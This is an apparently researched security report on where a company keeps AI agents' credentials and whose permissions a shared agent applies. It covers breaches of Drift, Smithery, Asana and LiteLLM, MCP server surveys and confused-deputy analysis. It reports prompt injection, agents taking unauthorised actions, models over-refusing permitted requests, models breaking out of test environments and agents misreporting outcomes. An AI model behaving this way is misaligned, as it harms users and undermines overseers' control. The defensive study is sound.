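The company would also need to know how often real attackers compromise its machines, and whether this happens more often where employees install their own MCP servers. A large company's incident records might show this, but a company of 400 people would probably have to pool its data with others.

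If the testers reached much more from laptops with local keys than from those with only a managed agent, that would support the claim that personal agents enlarge the attack surface. If a broker removed most of the difference, the company could keep personal agents and move only their keys off the laptops. If all three groups gave similar results, the employees' ordinary logins would be the main problem, and moving the agents' keys would do little to fix it.

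## What an attacker gains from the central service

A central service takes the agents' keys off 400 laptops and stores them in one place. Supporters of personal agents argue that this place becomes the company's most valuable target. Attackers broke into two suppliers of such services in 2025 and 2026, and two others had serious flaws that no attacker is known to have used. In the published accounts, all of these incidents had more ordinary causes than prompt injection, such as a key that nobody revoked and a token with too many permissions.

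### The tokens that Salesloft Drift kept for its customers

Drift is a website chatbot sold by Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Customers connected it to their systems, especially Salesforce's customer-record service, and Drift stored the OAuth tokens for those connections. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, into how those tokens were stolen. Attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account in March 2025, downloaded code and searched for more secrets. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

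From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers searched the copied data for Amazon keys, passwords and database tokens. The support analyst's customer records could contain similar secrets if customers have ever emailed a password to the support desk, and putting the agents' own keys in a vault would not protect those secrets.

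How much each customer stood to lose in the Drift breach depended on what it had connected to Drift. Salesloft first told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem didn't affect them. Eight days later, Google reported that the attackers had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. The software company Elastic, for example, found no effect on its Salesforce data but found that one email account was exposed.

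Central storage also made it easier to end the theft. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the active tokens for Drift's Salesforce connection at once. Customers who had given Drift a fixed API key for another service had to revoke it themselves with its provider. But Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, so every customer lost the chatbot, including those whose data the attackers never touched.

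A fairly simple restriction, accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's own network addresses, might have prevented much of this. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of addresses, and many of the attackers' addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A service with this restriction would have refused requests from those Tor addresses. The company of 400 could apply the same restriction to its broker wherever a service allows it, although this wouldn't stop an attacker who sends requests through the broker.

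The attackers used the tokens directly and did not need the chatbot's language model. The theft is therefore strong evidence about the danger of storing many customers' tokens together, but not about how agents behave.

### Smithery's hosting and Asana's mixed-up customers

Smithery is a registry of MCP servers that also hosts many of them. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian found that a mistake in Smithery's build process let an outsider read files on the machine that prepared the servers. One file contained a token for uploading software to Smithery's cloud provider. The token had far more permissions than that job required, and anyone holding it could run commands on 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers.

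The researchers recorded the traffic reaching one server and found an API key in a request. Whoever controls a gateway can read the keys that pass through it, including any it doesn't store. They can also change the results the gateway returns, for instance by adding hidden instructions for the agents that read them. A company therefore has to protect its gateway even if it keeps no long-lived secrets there.

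GitGuardian estimates that an attacker could have collected keys from thousands of Smithery's users, but it found no evidence that anyone did. Smithery replaced the token the day after the researchers reported the flaw, and completed the fix a day later.

The project management software company Asana has an MCP server that lets AI applications query a customer's projects and tasks. In a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana told customers that a bug could have shown some of their information to other companies' MCP users. It estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The incident involved no outside attack or token theft.

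People normally reached the server through AI applications, but a conventional web service can mix up its customers in the same way, and Asana didn't blame a model in its notice. A company that runs its own central service doesn't share it with other customers, but a similar error could expose one department's data to another. If the service mixed up two channels, for example, the support team might see personnel records.

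### How an agent platform's key led to a poisoned gateway

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs use AI models from many providers. It also offers an MCP gateway for tools. Companies usually run LiteLLM themselves, and it can store their keys for the model providers. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of it.

The second attack began with LiteLLM's own agents. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it from a mistake in May:

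1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to the company's agent platform, an experimental system for coding agents. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that the keys in it needed revoking, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. There they found the GitHub token that the agents used to open pull requests. It came from the account of the organisation's owner, and nobody had narrowed its permissions.
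3. With that token, the attacker ran jobs in the company's automated build system to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off protections on the release system and point it at malicious code. They then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

Of these incidents, this one most resembles a compromise of managed agent access. The company had put a powerful token in a central platform so that agents could do a fairly limited job. The platform's master key gave the attacker access to the token itself, so they didn't have to trick an agent into misusing it. A service account that could only open pull requests in a few repositories would have been much less useful to them.

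LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. Earlier that week, it had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token. Requiring two people's approval gives little protection if one credential can cancel the requirement.

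The malicious release stole credentials from the machines that installed it. It also took model providers' keys from the gateway's database, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the security company SafeDep. A company that had moved those keys off its laptops could therefore have lost them through an update to the gateway.

Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. The number of victims is unknown, since one automated system can download a package many times, and no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

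LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traced the earlier attack, in March, to a different cause, a compromised security scanner in the company's build process. The malware used in the attack searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords. It didn't reach customers who ran the official Docker image of the gateway, because the image used fixed versions of the packages it depended on. A programmer who installed the package on a laptop that morning didn't have this protection.

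In October, the attacker's version did reach the official Docker images, including the one labelled `latest`. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected. The company of 400 could reduce this risk by choosing an exact version of its gateway and testing each update before installing it, although this would delay urgent security fixes.

A gateway can also leak keys without an attacker. In March, LiteLLM reported that a bug in its content checks could copy customers' API keys into its logs in plain text. Anyone with access to a customer's monitoring system might have been able to read them. A central service's logs therefore need nearly as much protection as its vault.

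### How long the problems went unnoticed

Estimates of detection time depend on which event they are measured from. Krebs on Security (2025) dates Salesloft's first notice to 20 August, 12 days after the data theft began but five months after the attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account. For Asana, the 1 May launch date reported by Lyons sets an upper limit on detection time, because the bug can't have affected customers before then.

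| Incident | Earliest known start | Discovery | Time unnoticed | Part played by agents |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Salesloft Drift | 22 March 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 151 days | None; the attackers used a chatbot's stored tokens |
| Smithery | Unknown | 10 June 2025, by researchers | Unknown | The servers provided tools to agents, but the flaw was in the hosting |
| Asana | 1 May 2025 at the earliest | 4 June 2025 | Up to 34 days | People used the server through AI applications |
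| LiteLLM, March | 24 March 2026, when the packages appeared | The same day | At most a few hours | None in the attack; the package is a gateway that agents can use |
| LiteLLM, October | 10 October 2026 | 21 October 2026 | 11 days | The attacker took a token from an agent platform |

Reports differ on how long the March packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, but according to an alert on England's NHS Digital website, they were removed almost three hours after the upload.

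LiteLLM noticed the October release within about 80 minutes but had missed the attacker's activity inside its systems for 11 days. A malicious package is conspicuous because thousands of strangers can inspect it, whereas copying a token from a private platform leaves far fewer signs. Wang believes the attacker used several people's tokens partly to attract less attention in the audit logs. A company could improve its chances of detecting a theft by having each service raise an alert when someone uses the broker's credential from anywhere except the broker.

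The exposed master key went unused for 136 days before the attacker entered the platform with it. Revoking that one key during that time would have closed this route.

### Two surveys of MCP servers on the internet

Individual breaches can't show how well tool servers are protected in general. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 7,973 working MCP servers. They then recorded what each server required from a client:

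| Requirement | Servers | Share |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who finds a server in the first row can use its tools. The researchers examined a random selection of these servers, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One exception was a customer-record server that its owner had meant for internal use. Any visitor could have retrieved more than 5,000 records from it, with names, phone numbers and addresses.

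That single case is more useful to the 400-person company than the 40.55% figure, because the same mistake could expose its own customer records. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly closed test environments to the internet, and that its models had broken into real systems from those environments.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers for OAuth flaws and found 325, with at least one in every server. The most common kind, found in 96.6% of the servers, involved automatic registration, which lets a new client program sign itself up without an administrator. But the researchers could test only servers that offered automatic registration, and they excluded 316 others because strict company access controls blocked their access. A well-run private gateway would probably have been among those 316, so the result doesn't mean that every company's OAuth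 setup is faulty.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further by testing how servers behaved when someone called their tools. In July 2026, he scanned the internet, confirmed 640 servers and audited 414 of them. He found 68 flaws serious enough to report, including ways to manipulate database queries and to make a server contact its cloud provider's internal systems.

Padilla also found that 91.8% of the audited servers lacked OAuth. A server that requires a fixed key also lacks OAuth, so the share open to everyone may be lower. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%. Selection may explain part of the difference, because an outsider with no credentials can test tools only on servers that let them in. Many of the servers seem to have been short-lived experiments. Of those confirmed in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared by the next, about three days later.

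Neither survey can be used to estimate the risk to a private gateway. Both deal with outsiders who connect over the public internet, and Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude companies' internal networks from their threat model. A gateway that accepts connections only from the company's own network would not appear in either sample. It is more likely to be compromised through a stolen employee login, a malicious update or an administrator's leaked key, none of which the surveys measure.

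The results apply more closely if the company puts its gateway on the public internet, perhaps so that vendor-hosted agents can reach it. The company should then test the gateway from outside, first checking whether a client without a token can list or run any tools. It should run the same test on gateways it believes are private, which the owner of the customer-record server evidently had not done.

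### Expected loss and worst-case loss

Moving all the company's credentials into one vault doesn't change the expected loss if the vault is as likely to be compromised as each machine. If each of the company's 400 machines holds 12 credentials and has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, the expected loss is 400 × 0.01 × 12, or 48 credentials a year. If a single vault holds all 4,800 credentials and has the same 1% chance, the expected loss is 0.01 × 4,800, which is also 48.

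The average loss is the same, but it is spread very differently across years. If attackers compromise the machines independently, the company will lose some credentials in about 98% of years, usually from a handful of machines. In slightly under 1% of years, attackers will compromise ten or more machines and take at least 120 credentials. The vault loses all its credentials in 1% of years and none in the rest.

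A company can routinely replace four employees' credentials each year, but replacing all 4,800 at once is an emergency that could stop most of its work. After the October attack, LiteLLM removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation and began revoking every token for its internal systems and vendors.

The comparison changes if the machines don't fail independently or if the vault is safer than a laptop. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates:

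| Case | Expected loss per year | Large losses |
| :-- | --: | :-- |
| 400 machines, each with an independent 1% chance | 48 | 120 or more credentials in just under 1% of years |
| The same machines, plus a 5% chance of malware that reaches 100 of them together | About 107 | 1,200 or more in about 5% of years |
| One vault with a 1% chance | 48 | All 4,800 in 1% of years |
| One vault with a 0.1% chance | 4.8 | All 4,800 in 0.1% of years |
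| Ten separate vaults of 480 credentials, each with an independent 1% chance | 48 | 480 or more in about 10% of years |

Malware that spreads through a popular package removes much of the advantage of keeping credentials on separate machines. In the second case, the expected loss more than doubles, and the company loses a quarter of its credentials to a single bad update. If the whole 1% risk came from malware that reached all 400 machines together, the company would lose all 4,800 credentials in 1% of years, the same as with the vault. The attacks on Nx and LiteLLM make this a realistic concern, although the October release could steal from a gateway's database as well as from laptops.

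If machines are compromised independently, the vault has the lower expected loss whenever its yearly chance of compromise is below that of a single machine. With the added malware, the vault's chance only has to be below about 2.2%. That seems achievable for a well-run vault, because nobody has to read email, browse the web or install programming packages on it. But attackers have more reason to spend months on a system that holds 4,800 credentials than on one laptop. We can't tell from the known breaches which effect is larger, because nobody has counted the central services that attackers tried and failed to enter.

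How much an attacker gains also depends on who runs the service. Drift's tokens gave access to hundreds of organisations, whereas a vault run by the company of 400 would contain only that company's credentials. A vendor probably has more security staff, but it is a more attractive target, and one breach can affect every customer. The company might reasonably prefer its own vault if it has people who can maintain it, and otherwise a vendor's service that doesn't store long-lived keys.

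Counting credentials also leaves out how much each one can do. If a managed agent's account for the usage database can read every customer's data, stealing that one credential may be as harmful as stealing all 400 employees' logins to the database. If the agent has 12 service accounts and a 1% chance of losing every credential, the expected loss is only 0.12 credentials, which can make the improvement look much larger than it is. A fairer calculation would weight each credential by the records it can read or change and by how long it keeps working after a theft.

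Even with the vault, a compromised laptop can cause some loss, because malware on it can steal the analyst's ordinary logins and send requests through the broker.

Dividing the vault into ten limits the worst case but leaves the average loss the same. In the last row of the table, the company loses credentials more often, but usually only a tenth of them at a time. This works only if an attacker can't open all ten vaults the same way. LiteLLM's attacker got from one platform to the whole GitHub organisation because the platform held the owner's token. The company of 400 could store the support team's credentials separately from the engineers', with different administrators for each, but it would gain little if the same account could reset both.

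## Whose permission counts when a shared agent acts on a request

An employee can use a shared agent to get data she isn't allowed to see, without stealing a credential. Suppose the 400-person company's agent has an account that can read the payroll system, and the support analyst asks the agent what her colleagues earn. The payroll system receives a valid request from an account with permission to make it. She gets the salaries unless something along the way checks the request against her own permissions.

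### Whether a natural-language interface limits anyone

A conventional interface offers a fixed list of operations. On a web form for usage data, the analyst can choose a customer and a month, but she can't retrieve a salary because the programmers never built that operation. With a language interface, she can ask for anything and the model chooses which of the agent's tools to use, so she can do whatever the tools permit unless the model refuses.

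An administrator might add an instruction telling the agent never to discuss pay. Anthropic describes such instructions in Claude Tag as "guidance, not an enforced guardrail" and tells administrators to block actions with access controls instead. By default, any channel member who belongs to the company's Claude organisation can edit the channel's instructions, so the analyst might be able to delete that instruction.

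Removing one tool may not help either if another tool can produce the same result. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes that a company might want to control, such as reading a credentials file, and reports which ones three coding agents could bring about in each mode. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts file editing, but the agent still has a shell, so it can bring about the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, which leaves only 76 outcomes. Similarly, taking away the payroll tool would achieve little if the agent could still open the finance team's spreadsheets.

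### How well models judge who may ask

A model can't apply the analyst's permissions without information about who she is and what she may do. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced the code of OpenClaw and three related agent systems and found that none gives the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of the user's permissions. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines failures that occur when the right decision depends on facts about the organisation that the model never receives.

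SudoBench tests how a model responds to requests when it is told what the user is permitted to do. Its scenarios take place in a fictional consulting firm where only the Head of Strategy may open personnel files. Each of its 135 pairs contains the same request twice, with one fact changed, such as the user's permissions. The model should act in one case and refuse in the other, and it passes a pair only if it gets both right.

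Without the deciding fact, ten models passed an average of 5.8% of pairs and carried out both requests in 55%. When the system supplied the relevant permissions and the verified author of each document, they passed 49%. They then refused most forbidden requests, but still failed to complete 37% of the permitted ones. The reason they gave most often was that the material was sensitive. Code that blocked every forbidden call would raise the pass rate only to 63%, because it wouldn't stop the models from declining permitted requests.

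Siu and colleagues ran each scenario once, in April and May 2026, on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may well do better when they have the facts, but without them they could do better only by chance, because the two requests in a pair are then identical.

Agents also exceed their authority when the user is entitled to give the task. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents took actions the user hadn't authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when it didn't, although the tasks that prompted a question may have differed in other ways.

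A company could have a separate model review each action. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave reviewing models the policy, the request and the evidence of permission. On 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control engines, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, wrongly approving one request and wrongly refusing ten. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests. A second reviewer added after Qwen3.5-27B blocked the one request it had wrongly approved, but also refused another 171 permitted requests.

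The 99.1% figure is good evidence that a capable model can apply a written policy. However, the correct answers came from the engines, so a company with rules in that form can run the engine instead. A reviewing model is more useful for permissions that exist only in prose, such as an email handing a task to a colleague.

Even a low error rate matters when people can keep trying. If a model wrongly allows 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who rephrases a request 50 times has about a 40% chance of success (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A check in code beneath the model doesn't have this weakness if it uses only the proposed tool call, the requester's verified identity and a stored policy. Rephrasing the request can lead the model to propose a different call, but the policy still limits the requester to the same set of permitted calls.

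### Hardy's compiler and the billing file

Programs misused their authority in this way long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output from a compiler they used.

Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record which language features people used. The statistics were kept in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write files there. The same directory contained the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the compiler destroyed the billing information.

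According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, but could not specify which one it was using. It should have written the debugging output with the user's authority and the statistics with its own. Checking the file name wouldn't have solved this, because some users had good reasons to write in SYSX and every new sensitive file would have required another change to the compiler.

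Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. A request to overwrite the billing file on the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the change didn't cover resources other than files.

Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would have its own for the statistics file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

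A shared agent is harder to secure than the compiler because the analyst's message can affect every tool the model chooses and every argument it writes, while the compiler's user could influence its output only through one file name.

### The formal definition, applied to a salary request

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the confused deputy a formal definition for agents. They represent permissions as a graph G = (S, R). S contains people, agents, tools and data sources, and a pair (a, b) belongs to R if a may access b. When an agent accesses a target for a user, it is a confused deputy if

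(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

Their example is an employee who asks to see everyone's salary. If the support analyst makes that request through a shared agent with its own payroll account, it proceeds like this:

1. She writes the request in a channel, where her login establishes who she is.
2. The model chooses the payroll tool and writes a query.
3. The harness runs the query with the agent's credential.
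4. The payroll system finds that (agent, payroll) is in R and returns the salaries.
5. The agent posts them in the channel.

Nothing in this sequence looks up (analyst, payroll). The agent doesn't need to misunderstand her, and nobody needs to inject an instruction.

The framework classifies this as a failure of source authorisation, meaning that the agent followed a command from someone who wasn't authorised to give it. But in the framework's combined formula, that condition tests only whether the source is authenticated, and the analyst passes that test. The request would violate a different condition, data isolation, because salary data would flow to someone the graph doesn't allow to have it. A company could easily make the same mistake by requiring everyone to log in to the agent and treating the login as permission.

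Much of the framework depends on information that is hard to obtain, such as which piece of text caused the model to act. Checking the salary request requires less information. If the harness passes on the analyst's verified identity with each tool call, ordinary code can look up whether she may read payroll data.

### What agent frameworks check before running a tool

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software library that supplies the agent's loop and runs its tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) and work by Dantuluri and Sundi examined whether popular frameworks check permissions before a tool runs.

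Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes capability gating, which is choosing the tools an agent has, from deciding whether the agent may make a particular call with particular arguments. His use of "capability" differs from Hardy's. A framework might check that a refund tool exists and that the amount is a number, then pay whatever account the model puts in the call.

| Software | Study | Method | Default behaviour |
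| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| LangChain and LangGraph | Mellafe Zuvic | Read the public code and ran an unauthorised call in LangChain | Limits the tools but not the values passed to them |
| LlamaIndex | Mellafe Zuvic | Read the public code and ran a similar demonstration | The same |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Mellafe Zuvic | Read the public code | Limits actions and key permissions, but doesn't check each payment's details |
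| LangGraph | Dantuluri and Sundi | Ran attacks with a script in place of the model | Prevented none of four threats |
| CrewAI and AutoGen | Dantuluri and Sundi | Inspected the code that runs tools | No built-in protection against the four threats |
| MCP's authorisation rules | Dantuluri and Sundi | Read the specification | Partial protection against stolen tokens, none against the other three threats |

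In his demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic uses a fixed output in place of a model that an attacker has compromised. The output is a call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, and LangChain executes it on a simulated payment system. He then sends the same call through ScopeGate, a checking program he wrote. ScopeGate rejects any tool, argument or amount outside a policy the operator wrote in advance, requires an identifier that prevents accidental repeats, and denies the call if anything goes wrong.

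ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls that another model made over 40 attempts while learning from each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. These tests are small and use the developer's own attacks. Code can also easily get an authorisation check wrong. An earlier version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that passes a simple check for amounts that are too large.

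ScopeGate also doesn't settle whose permission counts. In the published algorithm, the session supplies only the identifier that prevents repeats, and the policy is the same for everyone, so a policy that allows the payroll query allows it for the analyst too. To distinguish between users, the company would have to load a policy for each person or add the user's identity to the check.

Dantuluri and Sundi, whose simulation of narrow grants is described earlier, consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions through injection, and a compromised sub-agent. They derive eight requirements for a secure system. Two of these are that each handover between agents can only narrow permissions and that the model never makes the authorisation decision. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of the eight requirements by default.

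Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product of this kind, so they have an interest in finding a gap. Their MCP ratings are somewhat uncertain because two of their tables differ on how far the standard covers key rotation, revocation and audit. But Mellafe Zuvic independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph, and anyone can check the code.

None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and a developer can add one, so neither study shows that companies' finished agents lack these checks. But given the results, the 400-person company shouldn't assume that a framework includes them. Speed is no reason to leave them out, since Dantuluri and Sundi's own broker took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision.

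### Channel membership as access control

Claude Tag checks permissions in code, but it checks the channel's permissions rather than the requester's. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) points out that nothing links the person who tags the agent to that person's own permissions in the connected service. Slack's own GitHub integration instead uses each person's GitHub login, even in a shared channel.

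Whoever controls a channel's membership therefore controls part of the company's access to data, as Anthropic's documentation states explicitly. In most Slack workspaces anyone can join a public channel, so the join policy determines who can use whatever access the channel has. A company can also assign access by channel name, for example by giving incident-handling tools to every channel whose name starts with `inc-`. Anyone who can rename a channel can then change what the agent can do there.

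Tenable adds that for services such as Google Drive, the agent reuses the login of the administrator who connected them, so it is especially important to follow Anthropic's advice not to connect personal accounts.

Tenable notes that the design also limits people, since an engineer with broad access can't use that access through the channel's agent. The agent therefore writes only in places an administrator has chosen. Tenable recommends reviewing channel membership together with the agent's access, requiring approval for invitations to sensitive channels, and using each person's own access where the task allows. It sent its concerns to Anthropic on 30 June. Anthropic explained the design within three hours and later passed Tenable's comments on the setup process to its product team.

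Anthropic designed Claude Tag this way deliberately, and it still advises setting each channel's access to suit the least-privileged member. That advice works when permissions are nested, so that each senior person can see everything a junior person can, and more. The support team's permissions aren't nested. If ten analysts share a channel and each may read usage data for a separate group of 30 customers, no analyst is the least privileged. The administrator would have to either remove usage data from the channel or let each analyst read the other 270 customers' data. A new member can also change what access is appropriate, so the company has to review the channel's access whenever someone joins.

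### Three permission rules and the tasks they block

A shared agent could take any action its own accounts allow, any action the requester's accounts allow, or only actions that both allow. In channels, Claude Tag uses the permissions of the agent's accounts. Anthropic has planned but not released a user-level check that would require both the agent's and the requester's accounts to allow an action. According to Tenable, companies will also be able to rely on user identity alone in a given channel.

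Suppose the company's agent can read every customer's usage data, edit but not delete customer records, and read payroll data for a monthly cost report. It also writes to an activity log that no employee may edit. The analyst can read usage data for her own customers and can edit or delete any customer record.

| Task | Agent's permissions (A) | User's permissions (U) | Only what both allow (A ∩ U) |
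| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Read usage data for one of her customers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read usage data for a colleague's customer | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read colleagues' salaries | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Delete a customer record | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Add an entry to the activity log | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Prepare a nightly usage report with no user present | Allowed | Blocked, as there is no user | Blocked, as there is no user |
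| Change all customers' billing contacts after reading a hidden instruction | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

If the system checks only the agent's permissions, the analyst gets the salaries. Checking only hers prevents that but lets the agent delete records, which the company may never want an agent to do. Allowing only what both permit avoids both problems and is the safest of the three rules for requests like hers, although a colleague covering for a sick analyst would first need an administrator to extend his access.

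The rule requiring both the user's and the agent's permission can't apply to everything, because the agent has to write to an activity log that the analyst has no right to change. Similarly, the compiler in Hardy's story had to write to a statistics file that its users had no right to change. Requiring both permissions would have protected Tymshare's billing records, but it would also have prevented the compiler from recording statistics. The company should therefore let fixed code write the log with the agent's authority, and apply the combined rule to calls the model makes on the analyst's behalf.

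None of the rules stops the hidden instruction. Comparing permissions can show that the analyst is allowed to make a change, but not that she asked for it, so the company also needs narrow tools.

The company could name an employee as the nightly report's owner and check that person's permissions on every run. The report would then stop when its owner left, and its access might grow when its owner was promoted. Claude Tag avoids both problems by using the channel's access. But Anthropic documents that anyone in a channel can ask the agent to schedule a task, so a person who belongs to the channel for one afternoon could set up a report that keeps running long after they leave.

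A narrow grant for each task works better. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which trusted code turns the user's authorisation into a grant that specifies the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations and the destinations. The agent can pass on part of the grant but can't add to it, and revoking the grant stops everything that depends on it. The nightly report could have a grant to read usage totals and post them in one channel. An administrator would approve the grant once and set an end date. The prototype doesn't include expiry, but its designers note that a company could add it.

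Two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 tests with injected instructions, and DelegateGuard blocked it every time. In a test over several turns, it reduced the leak rate from 84% to 20%. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor of this kind can't eliminate leaks if it ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends. For example, an agent that may email one customer can put another customer's data in the email. The monitor also can't correct an original grant of permission that is too broad.

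In a shared channel, the company also has to consider who will read the answer. A personnel manager and the agent may both be allowed to see salaries, so even the combined rule permits the manager's request for them. But if the agent replies in the channel, everyone there learns the salaries. The harness would have to check the permissions of everyone who can read the reply, or send it privately. It would also have to keep the figures out of the thread's history and the agent's saved notes, because the agent could later reveal them when answering someone else's question.

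### Checking permissions on the server before the model reads the data

Keeping salaries out of a reply is much easier if they never enter the model's prompt. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026), a proposal from two Red Hat engineers, applies this idea to systems whose infrastructure is shared by several tenants, meaning customers or departments. Search tools rank documents by relevance, not by who may read them, so one tenant's confidential document can be the best match for another tenant's question.

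Their remedy is to return a document d for a query q from user u only if it passes two tests:

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit,

where θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy. The server labels each document with its owner when it stores it. It checks the policy before searching and filters the results again before the model sees them. The whole agent loop also runs on the server, so a user's own program can't skip the check. Arceo and Narsing built this into OGX, an open-source server. *OGX* (2026), a later description of the software, confirms that it authorises tool calls centrally as well.

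The experiment used three invented departments with 100 documents each. Arceo and Narsing varied whether the agent loop ran on the user's side or on the server, and whether the permission filter was on. Without the filter, 98–100% of attempts to find another department's documents succeeded, wherever the loop ran, and with it none did. The filter also stopped all 90 prompt injection attempts, 62–80% of which succeeded when it was off.

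The near-total leakage is unsurprising, since a search with no permission filter returns the documents someone asks for. The more useful finding is that moving the loop to a central server did almost nothing by itself to stop one department from reading another's documents. Supporters of managed agents therefore can't count central hosting as a limit on what users can learn. Once a filter exists, central hosting does make it harder to bypass, because a compromised program on the user's side could otherwise call an unfiltered search.

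Filtering added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer. Running the loop on the server added about three seconds and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle at busy times. The filter can also hide documents the user is allowed to read if the database picks the best matches from everyone's documents before filtering, because other tenants' documents can fill the list. In a test of this method with 50,000 pieces of text, the top five results contained only 0.2% of the relevant material. Databases that filter during the search avoid this problem.

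Arceo and Narsing measured leaks only between departments, and only when agents searched for documents. For the support team, the company would need the same check for each analyst and each customer, including when tools change records. The simplest way may be to have the usage database check permissions, using a token that identifies both the analyst and the agent. If a service can't read such a token, the gateway has to keep its own copy of the permissions and update it whenever they change.

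### A test for a deployed shared agent

None of these studies tested a shared agent that a company uses. The company of 400 could test its own with the paired design from SudoBench, using two test employees and decoy salary records that only one of them is allowed to read. Both send the agent the same words in new threads, and the pair passes only if the employee with permission gets the data and the other doesn't. The testers should judge this from the payroll system's log and the data that comes back, because an agent can report a refusal or a success that didn't happen.

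They should then try less direct routes for the employee without permission:

- rewording the request, or asking for an average that reveals one person's pay
- asking the agent to run a script that queries the payroll system
- replying in a thread where the permitted employee has already received the data
- scheduling a task and reading its output the next day
- joining a channel with more access, or renaming one.

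Refusals in such a test could come from the model or from code beneath it. To find out which, the testers should replace the model with a script that sends the forbidden tool call in a session with the second employee's identity attached. If the call succeeds, the earlier refusals came from the model, and no code beneath it enforces her permissions.

A company that relies on the model's refusals would need very many trials to test them. If the model refuses all of 300 independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate someone who tries 50 times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If the script fails on every route and the permitted employee can still do her work, the company has good evidence that its shared agent respects individual permissions. If the script succeeds, the company should treat everyone who can write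 to the agent as having all of the agent's access, and choose the agent's accounts accordingly.

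## Which arrangement leaves a record that can be trusted

Suppose the support analyst asked an agent in June to add the previous month's usage to customer 1042's record. In December the customer complains that its invoices have been going to a stranger, and the company finds that the billing contact changed on the morning the analyst made her request. An investigator has to work out what happened from the records that still exist.

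He needs six facts: who asked for the work, what the agent read, what it decided, which call it made, which account it used and what effect the call had. Four kinds of record may contain some of them:

| Fact | Conversation | Harness log | Gateway or broker log | Service's own log |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
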